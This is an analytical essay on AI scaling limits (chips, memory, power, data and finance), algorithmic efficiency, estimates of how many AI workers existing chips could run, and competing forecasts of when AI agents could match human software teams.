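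Some limits are physical, and no amount of money can remove them. A transistor, for example, cannot be smaller than an atom. Shortages of memory chips or power lines are easier to overcome because they raise prices, which gives companies a reason to build more, though building can take years.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Each chip can in theory do about 2.5×10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 20% of that speed, the cluster would do 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. The same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of the trained model.

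### Dettmers's case that scaling is nearly over

Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that scaling, which means improving AI by training it with more computation, has only a year or two left. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, known for methods that let models run on less memory.

Dettmers's argument starts with the movement of data. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy needed to multiply, but the time and energy needed to fetch grow with distance. Large caches, which are memories built into the processor, are slower than small ones that use the same technology because they are further from the part that does the arithmetic. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers says a designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ operations a second on one chip, but the memory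 could not supply enough data to keep it busy.

Dettmers then argues that chip designers have nearly used up the ways around this problem. In his view, performance for the money peaked around 2018, and the gains since have come from features that can be added only once. The main example is precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed and halves the memory needed, and designers have gone from 16 bits to 8, then to 4. He expects the remaining gains, from connecting chips better within a rack or data centre, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

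His third step is a general claim that linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. New ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones, and experiments get more expensive, as they have in particle physics. For years, chips improved exponentially, so roughly steady spending bought steady progress. Once chips stop improving, each further advance costs a multiple of the last.

Dettmers gives no figures for this, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly costs could rise. Suppose each equal gain in a model's performance takes ten times as much computation, and the latest model cost $100 million to train. If chips became ten times cheaper between models, every new model would still cost $100 million, but if they stopped getting cheaper, the fourth new model would cost $1 trillion.

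Dettmers accepts that AI is useful. He dictated the essay and had AI write more than 95% of its text. He also counts physical labour as part of AGI and thinks that the data robots need is too expensive to collect. His point about physical labour doesn't apply to the software team, whose work is all done at a desk.

### Unused performance in existing chips

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed, and that running a model often uses less than 10%. He also pointed out that existing models had been trained on old hardware, so they did not yet reflect the newest clusters, which have more than 100,000 chips each.

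Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% in training would triple the useful work from the same chips, and raising it from 5% to 20% in inference would quadruple it. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so training could gain at most a factor of five this way. The spare capacity Fu identifies would last a few years but would not be a new source of growth. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* presents a more ambitious claim, that designing models, software and chips together can combine many twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take nearly seven doublings.

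Measurements of Nvidia's B200 chip partly support both Fu and Dettmers. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the speed at which the chip's memory delivers data should allow up to 3,047 tokens a second for a single user in one configuration. In practice, chips produce far fewer because they lose time starting and stopping many small programs. So there is plenty of unused performance, as Fu says, and delay is a large part of the problem, as Dettmers would expect. SemiAnalysis also finds that memory delays have not improved from one generation of chips to the next. But the amount of data that memory can deliver each second has grown two- to threefold with every generation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that chips have stopped improving.

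Fu had also expected gains from training at 4-bit precision. By June 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that Nvidia's 4-bit format worked for both training and inference at close to 16-bit accuracy. The gain was real, but it was the last item on Dettmers's list. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, and two bits only four, so designers have little left to gain by lowering precision further.

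When the two debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that agents were already useful and that much depends on how people use them, but disagreed about how much more performance hardware could deliver.

### The forecast after one year

Dettmers's deadline for the end of scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He also suggested that Google's latest Gemini model at the time might mark a plateau in AI progress. That has not happened, and METR's time horizons kept doubling within months throughout 2026. Progress had already been speeding up before he wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

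Anthropic's results show no plateau either. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, includes a chart of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training (lower is better). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the chart includes three unreleased models, and that the one from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores clearly higher on general ability than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

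Anthropic's Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to algorithmic progress rather than scaling. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the Astra cluster could train each of these in less than 23 days. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders usually overestimate the computation used for Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

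*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But the figure applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the largest ones could have used more. He considers 3×10²⁶ operations for Fable 5 and guesses 1.5×10²⁷ for a bigger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. If he is right, Anthropic is still scaling up, and it delayed its next large step by choice, not because it lacked chips.

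Models improved quickly in 2026, which is evidence against the prediction of a plateau. But they did so without large increases in training computation, so the year was a weak test of Dettmers's prediction that such increases would soon become unaffordable.

### How fast algorithms improve

Dettmers's argument therefore depends on whether better algorithms can replace the gains that used to come from better chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, even where the models had never taken the same tests, and compared how much computation different models had needed to reach the same level. They estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer could match a model trained with 6×10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁶ a year later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements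 About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year for algorithms, and 1.3-fold a year for the computation that a dollar buys.

Even if chips stop improving, as Dettmers predicts, and investors refuse to spend any more, AI could still progress because better algorithms would keep multiplying effective compute by 3 to 6 each year. By the end of 2030, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would be worth between 8×10²⁷ and 1.3×10²⁹ operations at today's efficiency.

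There are two reasons to expect algorithmic progress to slow under those conditions. First, researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Second, some ideas bring large gains only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If runs stopped growing, these gains would run out. Part of what Ho and colleagues measured as better algorithms might therefore be a benefit of scaling. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and asks the companies to publish data that would settle the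 question.

AI increasingly does the research itself, which pushes in the other direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that AI has already roughly doubled the company's rate of progress. But AI labour needs chips, so a shortage would slow research done by AI more than research done by humans.

Dettmers would reply that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is already close to the best that physics allows. But he also warns AI companies that software innovations could suddenly make their data centres much less valuable. That would take large innovations, which his case against AGI assumes will not happen, and the evidence from 2026 fits the warning better.

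His rule that linear progress needs exponential resources can also be true without limiting what AI is worth. In METR's data, the length of task that models can finish has risen exponentially as the models have steadily improved. If each equal step in ability doubles that length, then exponential growth in resources produces exponential growth in the length of task models can finish.

### How large training runs could get by 2030

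*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates of the limits on training, in the form of the largest training run that each constraint would allow by the end of the decade. The table shows its central estimates, all of which have wide ranges.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of a run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10²⁹ | 2,000 |
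| Chip production | 9×10²⁹ | 9,000 |
| Training data | 2×10³⁰ | 20,000 |
| Delays within and between chips | 3×10³¹ | 300,000 |

The last row is the closest to Dettmers's physical limit. Training is a long series of steps, each of which has to wait for the one before, and sending data between chips takes time however many chips there are. Epoch AI estimates that this limit exists but is the furthest away of the four. Power is the first limit to bind, and more money can loosen it.

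A developer now using 10²⁶ operations would have to increase its training computation 6.7-fold every year to reach 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2030, or about fivefold a year if it started from Nesov's 3×10²⁶. On these figures, physical supply is unlikely to stop training runs from growing before 2030, and developers may well choose to grow more slowly than supply allows.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older forecast based on 1,948 chips released between 2006 and 2021, predicts that the performance of chips made from ordinary transistors will plateau between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can no longer shrink. This partly supports Dettmers, though he expects progress to end sooner. Developers could still buy more chips after the plateau, but each would cost about as much as the one before.

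An older forecast shows how a trend can hit a limit without much harm to AI progress. In January 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and Compute*, which extended the previous decade's growth in training computation. It calculated that on this trend a leading model would cost more than the entire annual output of the United States by June 2026. If the computation that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the date would have moved only to May 2027. The trend has since broken. At an illustrative $4 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on the Astra cluster costs about $220 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of American output. Money did limit the growth of training runs, but the models of 2026 can still do far more than anything available in 2022.

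### Chips and memory

Chip supply matters more for running models than for training them. Training a model takes a few weeks on one large cluster, but millions of customers want to use it every day. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) describes scarce hardware as a hard cap on the number of requests the world's data centres can serve. Large cloud companies can train models, run them or rent out the chips, so these uses compete for the same supply.

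An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory beside it, and a specialised packaging process joins the two into one unit. A shortage of memory or packaging therefore limits the supply of AI chips even if factories can make more processors. The International Energy Agency (IEA) named memory and packaging among the bottlenecks for data centres in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

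Agents need especially large amounts of memory because a model working on a long task keeps a processed copy of everything it has read, called the key-value cache. Dettmers considers moving these caches efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure. An agent that has worked for hours on the accounting software uses much more memory than a chatbot that has answered one question, so a chip can serve fewer such agents at a time. Longer tasks could make the memory shortage worse even if the number of users stayed the same.

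More factories can end these shortages, so the shortages are not hard limits. Until they end, a firm that wants agents pays more or waits.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). Use grew that year despite tightening bottlenecks, according to the headline of the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). In *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of its World Energy Outlook, the IEA projects that under governments' stated policies use will double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which works out at 16% growth a year.

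Asianet Newsable attributes about three quarters of the expected increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts AI's electricity use in the United States, which hosts over half of the world's AI computing, at about 65 terawatt-hours a year, or about a sixth of that growth.

The obstacle is often getting power to the right place. Data centres wait for grid connections, and power equipment is in short supply. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead.

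These delays can determine where and when a data centre opens, but they have a modest effect on what AI can do compared with better algorithms. A sixfold increase in power over several years has about the same effect as one year of algorithmic efficiency gains at the rate Ho and colleagues found. If the IEA's forecast turned out to be double the actual figure, algorithms improving at that rate would make up the difference in less than five months.

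### Data

Models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply of good text is limited. *Will scaling work* is an essay written as a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic argues that developers have 100,000 times less data than they would need, and that no plausible improvement in efficiency could close the gap. The sceptic also doubts that models can generate the missing data themselves.

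Dettmers's own research since then weakens that argument, at least for programming. In January 2026, he described how his group trained a coding agent with just 32 chips. The group had found that data was the bottleneck and that collecting real examples of repaired software would be too slow, so it generated its own. It picked a random function in a working program and told an existing model that there was a bug somewhere downstream. Usually there was no such bug, but the model found something else worth improving, such as a missing check or muddled code. The group then had the model write up the problem and solve it a second time from the write-up. In an earlier version of the method, the group accepted an example if at least half of the lines in the two solutions matched, without running any tests.

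The method can produce thousands of training examples from one codebase. A firm can use them to train a medium-sized model on its private code in a couple of days with a few chips, and on that code the trained model rivals or beats the larger model that generated the examples. This matters for the software team, whose advantage over agents comes partly from knowing its own product. The method is less useful to a frontier developer because it needs a capable model to start from and mainly passes on what that model can already do.

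Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, but neither method helps much with work whose results take months to judge. The data shortage may therefore matter most for the long, hard-to-check work that human teams do and AI agents do badly. Of all the resource limits, it is the sceptics' strongest reason to expect a delay before agents match human teams.

### Money

Money could run short faster than chips or power. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England warned in November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that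 spends the money on the chip maker's products.

Share prices were already falling by then. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

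A fall in share prices makes the next data centre harder to finance, but existing models can still run. If investors withdrew altogether, owners would want to keep running the chips already installed as long as the income covered electricity and upkeep, even if they lost money on the chips themselves. AI work might become cheaper for a while, as internet traffic did after telecoms companies overbuilt their networks in the 1990s. The harm would come later, when nobody replaced the ageing chips and demand caught up with supply.

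A crash in 2027 would slow growth in the number of AI workers and probably the training of the largest models. Even if investment stopped growing, a sixfold gain from algorithms would raise effective compute ninefold a year, twice the rate in the earlier calculation. But companies short of cash would probably also cut research, which would lower that rate.

### Why greater efficiency can make chips scarcer

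Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model and to run it, but they may ease only the limit on training. A developer has to train a model of a given ability only once, so an algorithm that cuts the computation needed for training to a sixth also cuts the number of chips needed to a sixth.

Customers, however, can respond to cheaper AI by using more of it. Suppose a type of job comes to need a fifth of the computation, and its price falls in proportion. If firms then order ten times as many of these jobs, total computation doubles. Efficiency gains increase the demand for chips whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

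AI seems to be in that situation. At OpenAI, the value of the median researcher's agent use quadrupled in about two months of 2026, even though the price of a given level of ability was falling. Better training adds to the effect, because firms have more uses for a model that can do longer tasks, and each task takes more tokens. As capable models become easier to train, the shortage is therefore more likely to limit how much they can be run.

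### How many AI workers could today's chips run?

The effect of such a shortage depends on how much work the world's chips could do if people used them for nothing else. Let a full-time AI worker be whatever amount of AI does the work that one person does in a year of 250 eight-hour days. If the chips generate T tokens a day, a person's workday takes k tokens and each success takes n attempts, the number of AI workers is

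(T × 365) ÷ (k × n × 250).

The factor of 365/250 is there because chips also work at weekends.

Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, so a token takes about 9×10¹¹ operations. At 5% utilisation, in line with Fu's figure for inference, the Astra cluster's 100,000 chips would generate 1.2×10¹² tokens a day. If a workday takes a million tokens and half of all attempts succeed, the cluster could run about 880,000 AI workers, or nearly nine per chip. At $4 per chip-hour, each worker would cost about $4,000 a year.

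For the world's chips, the uncertainty is much greater:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per day (T) | 5×10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 2.3×10¹⁴ |
| Tokens per human workday (k) | 5 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Attempts per success (n) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Full-time AI workers | 3.7 million | 73 million | 670 million |
| As a share of the world's 3.6 billion workers | 0.1% | 2% | 19% |

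The estimates of daily token output come from two sources. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. The low case assumes that the whole world can generate five times as many, and the middle case ten times as many. The high case uses the electricity figures in *Photons = Tokens*. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, 65 terawatt-hours a year would produce 3.6×10¹⁴ tokens a day, and taking off 35% for training leaves 2.3×10¹⁴. This figure is too low for the world because it covers only the United States, but it may be too high for the largest models, which probably use more energy per token.

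The number of tokens needed for a workday is harder to estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses 500,000, based on how much older models wrote during research tasks of up to eight hours, and allows for a factor of ten either way. This gives OpenAI alone between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used 130 billion tokens over 880,000 agent-hours, or about 1.2 million every eight hours, which is close to the middle case. But figures from OpenAI's own staff suggest something closer to the low case, which has the fewest researchers. An average agent workday there costs $420, which would buy 14 million written tokens at GPT-5.5's list price. The low case uses 20 million tokens per success, and the middle case uses 2 million.

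All three cases count only the quantity of work. They assume that nobody uses the chips for chatbots, search or research, and that AI can do the work, although it can't yet do much of what the software team does in a year. They also leave out the computation agents use to reread their records. If rereading took up half of the chips' time, every figure would halve.

Even the low case amounts to 370,000 teams of ten, many more than the 50,000 projects in the scarcity example at the start. That is plenty for the first firms to reach parity but far too few for all firms, so a rush to replace office workers would use up the supply almost at once and drive up the price. In the high case, today's chips could already do a large part of the world's desk work.

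A higher price for computing would not affect every job equally. In the Astra example, computing for one AI worker costs $4,000 a year. Leaving aside the cost of checking, the price could rise fiftyfold before staff paid $200,000 a year became cheaper than AI. For staff paid $25 an hour, or $50,000 a year, it could rise about twelvefold. With low-case token use, computing costs $40,000 a year, and even a modest rise would make the lower-paid staff cheaper than AI. Scarce chips would therefore go first to replacing the best-paid people whose work AI can do, and the shortage would protect lower-paid jobs for longer.

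It might not protect them for very long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that if developers used a year's growth in inference computing to run more efficient models of the same ability, they could run 25 times as many copies. At that rate, the low case would grow from 3.7 million AI workers to about 90 million after one year and 2.3 billion after two. But firms that could already run enough copies of today's agents might prefer fewer copies of better agents, especially if those could do the parts of the software team's job that today's agents cannot.

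## Forecasts of which comes first

The sceptics conclude that AI will not match organised teams before resource limits bind. Nobody can date those limits exactly, because shortages take hold gradually. OpenAI's researchers were already short of computing power in 2026, yet models kept improving. The sceptics' conclusion is right only if a shortage is bad enough to stop AI from matching those teams, or to delay it by many years.

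A rough date for such a shortage is 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that AI has progressed largely because companies bought more chips, and that continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. AGI could arrive soon, during this build-up. If it doesn't, developers may need many years of small efficiency gains to reach it. Anyone who forecasts AGI for 2033 rather than 2029 therefore has to explain how AI will keep improving once spending levels off.

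### Ten conditions for cheap AGI

The fullest sceptical forecast, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, combines capability, cost and shortages in one calculation. They list ten conditions for AI to do nearly all valuable work at the same cost as humans by 2043. They estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the ten probabilities.

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
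|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Inference costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
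| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest number is for inference. To reach it, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They assume that an Nvidia H100, the leading chip of 2023, does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain's computing would then cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the price has to fall by about five orders of magnitude.

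They expect better chips to supply one or two of the five. The rest depends on how much computing AGI needs, and they give equal probability to ten possibilities, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16%, and those that cost almost exactly $25 add another 10 percentage points. If the threshold is $100 an hour, which is what the software team's members cost, the same method gives about 25%.

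### How the conditions have fared since 2023

The inference estimate now looks the least accurate. The earlier estimates for full-time AI workers put computing costs at $2 to $20 an hour, and OpenAI's average agent workday costs about $52 an hour at list prices. Even $52 is nearly 5,000 times less than the bottom of the 2023 range. The comparison covers only work that agents can already do, and harder work may need more computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did foresee how costs might fall this low. They were at least 99% sure that if human-cost AGI came by 2043, it would be because AI needed far less computing than a brain.

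They also concluded that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side", because walking robots, simulated worms, self-driving cars and AI for reading medical scans had all disappointed after years of work. Since then, time horizons on software tasks have grown to 27 hours without any replacement for the transformer. For desk work, 60% now looks low, although agents still cannot learn a job over months as an employee does.

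The argument about learning speed has held up better. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that if AI had to learn every profession that way, AGI invented shortly before 2043 would not be trained as a chemist or lawyer until about 2073. Their suggested ways around this include letting many copies practise in parallel and update a shared model. Developers now do something similar for programming and mathematics, though it helps much less with a product manager's job.

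Companies have expanded computing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Efficient inference also reduces how much companies must expand computing to run AGI. In the earlier example of OpenAI's Astra cluster, each chip ran about nine AI workers. At that rate, 100 million AI workers would need 11 million chips. A wafer holds roughly 30 such chips, so making them would take about 400,000 wafers, or 4 million if each worker used ten times as many tokens. Both figures are far closer to the 100,000 wafers that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered easy than to the billion they considered nearly impossible.

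No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that none of the three will do so by 2043 at 60%. If the risk were the same every year, having avoided them so far would raise that chance to 66%, and the chance of avoiding them until the end of 2030 would be 90%. But they expect the risk of war to rise as AGI approaches, which would make the next few years more dangerous than they would be under a constant risk.

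It is still unclear whether regulation will slow AI development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

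The software team needs no robots, so we can remove that condition. Doing so and treating cheap inference as certain raises the 0.4% to about 4%. Then raising the probabilities for algorithms, learning, and chips and power to 80% each brings it to 19%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that readers who put in their own numbers would struggle to get above 10%, but their question also covered physical work.

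### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

If ten conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only 35%. A forecaster can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if each estimate is a little cautious. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds".

They answer that multiplying probabilities can go wrong in two ways, and that they avoided both. The first is to overlook other routes to the same result, so they chose broad conditions that any route would have to meet. The second is to forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. They say they allowed for this, and that their estimate for expanding chip production would have been much lower if they had not assumed that cheap AGI already existed.

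The answer is sound in that multiplying gives the right result when every step is necessary and every probability is properly conditional. But several of the steps can be met to different degrees. For example, 100 million AI workers each running for 2,000 hours a year would cost $5 trillion a year at $25 an hour. At $2 an hour they would cost $400 billion, about ten times what Anthropic now spends on computing. A single probability of 46% covers both cases, although the second needs far less investment.

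Timing also links the conditions. A war that delays chip production by five years matters if AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2041, but not if it would have arrived in 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI would come late if it came at all, which left little time to recover from a setback. Evidence that AI is ahead of schedule should therefore raise the last five probabilities, not just the first five.

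AI that helps with research could improve algorithms, training methods and chips at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic that AI would rapidly speed up progress in hardware, where the laws of physics limit energy efficiency. Those laws do not limit algorithms in the same way, and the evidence of acceleration is strongest for algorithms.

### Extending METR's trend to a team's year

Optimists usually extend a trend instead of multiplying probabilities. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues found continues, the 50% time horizon will reach a person's working year in October 2028, after 6.2 more doublings, and the software team's 20,000 hours in September 2029, after 9.5.

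At those dates, agents would still fail half the time. If success keeps falling with task length as in the earlier example, where β is 0.6, agents would reach 80% reliability 8 months after those dates and 99% reliability 28 months after them.

The 20,000 hours are also the wrong target, because a team's year consists of many smaller tasks. Cotra (2026) observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that longer work is easier to divide. Several people cannot usefully share a one-hour job such as fixing a failing test, since each action depends on the one before. A month-long project divides fairly well, and people nearly always break a project of several years into milestones and share them out. She argues that few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Work on one hard mathematical conjecture might be an exception.

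Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully reduced to shorter tasks, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the whole that no list of tasks captures. If they could be, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. Dividing up a six-month project so that workers didn't need a sense of the whole might itself take two months, or about 330 hours. The software team's year-long project could take longer to plan.

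One of Cotra's colleagues at METR suggested measuring a project by the calendar time a large human team needs to finish it. By that measure, the software team's project is 2,000 hours long, because ten people finish it in one working year.

The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach each length under three assumptions about growth. The last column starts in October 2026 and uses the growth rate implied by OpenAI's data on real jobs.

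| Horizon needed | 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 27 hours, doubling every 7 months | 2.2 hours, doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (projects divide perfectly) | May 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 330 hours (planning takes two months) | December 2027 | December 2028 | October 2029 |
| 2,000 hours (the team's calendar time) | October 2028 | July 2030 | November 2030 |
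| 20,000 hours (one undivided task) | September 2029 | June 2032 | April 2032 |

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to METR's original seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027, on the theory that developers had made unusually fast gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the chips, developers cannot keep expanding it at that rate. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast extends through 2027.

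All but two of the dates fall before the end of 2030. Choosing 20,000 hours rather than 330 shifts them by about two to three and a half years, as much as the choice of growth rate does. But there is very little evidence on how well agents can divide up a year of work, and the experiments on teams of agents suggest that they often divide work badly.

These dates cannot prove that parity will come before a shortage, because the forecasts assume that no shortage interrupts the trend. In the years when horizons grew about threefold annually, training computation grew three- to fourfold annually. The faster growth in horizons since 2024 gives optimists more support. *METR Time Horizons* notes that growth in computing did not speed up to match, so progress may depend less on new chips than it once did.

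### What other forecasts count as success

The Forecasting Research Institute gives much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 it asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

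AI companies and people who follow them closely give dates within two years. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that progress is several months ahead of that scenario. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

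| Forecast or goal | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost | 0.4% chance by 2043 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
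| *AI 2027* | AI surpasses the best human programmers | March 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |

Much of the gap comes from the word "every". The panel's date is when AI would match humans in the last remaining occupation, which might be teaching or diplomacy. AI could match the software team's programmers in 2028 and its product manager in 2035 without contradicting a forecast of 2050. The panel's dates are also earlier than they would otherwise be because they assume that the event happens this century. If a forecaster thought there was an 80% chance of such AI by 2100, a median of 2050 under that assumption would mean only a 40% chance by 2050.

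OpenAI's target is narrower because it covers a single occupation, whose results are unusually easy for the company to test. It is also a company's aim, which is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with no commercial interest. Only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a price in their definition, and no entry in the table covers organised teams, so none of these dates is a forecast of when AGI will match such teams on cost and performance.

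### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% in September.

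This record suggests that the panel's dates are too late, but it does not justify replacing them with the companies' dates. Eighteen months is a short period, and AI companies work directly to raise benchmark scores and revenue. Forecasts about replacing people have often been too early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive and graded 27 of them too optimistic. They also recall that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would obviously outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, but seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists.

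Forecasters can overcorrect for past mistakes, as Cotra may have done in 2026. In January she predicted that METR's time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She decided she had been much too conservative and raised her forecast to over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to her first forecast, though the comparison is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks by then.

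### When AI does the research

The strongest reason to expect earlier dates is that AI now speeds up the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

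METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, research could get faster for some time before a shortage slows it.

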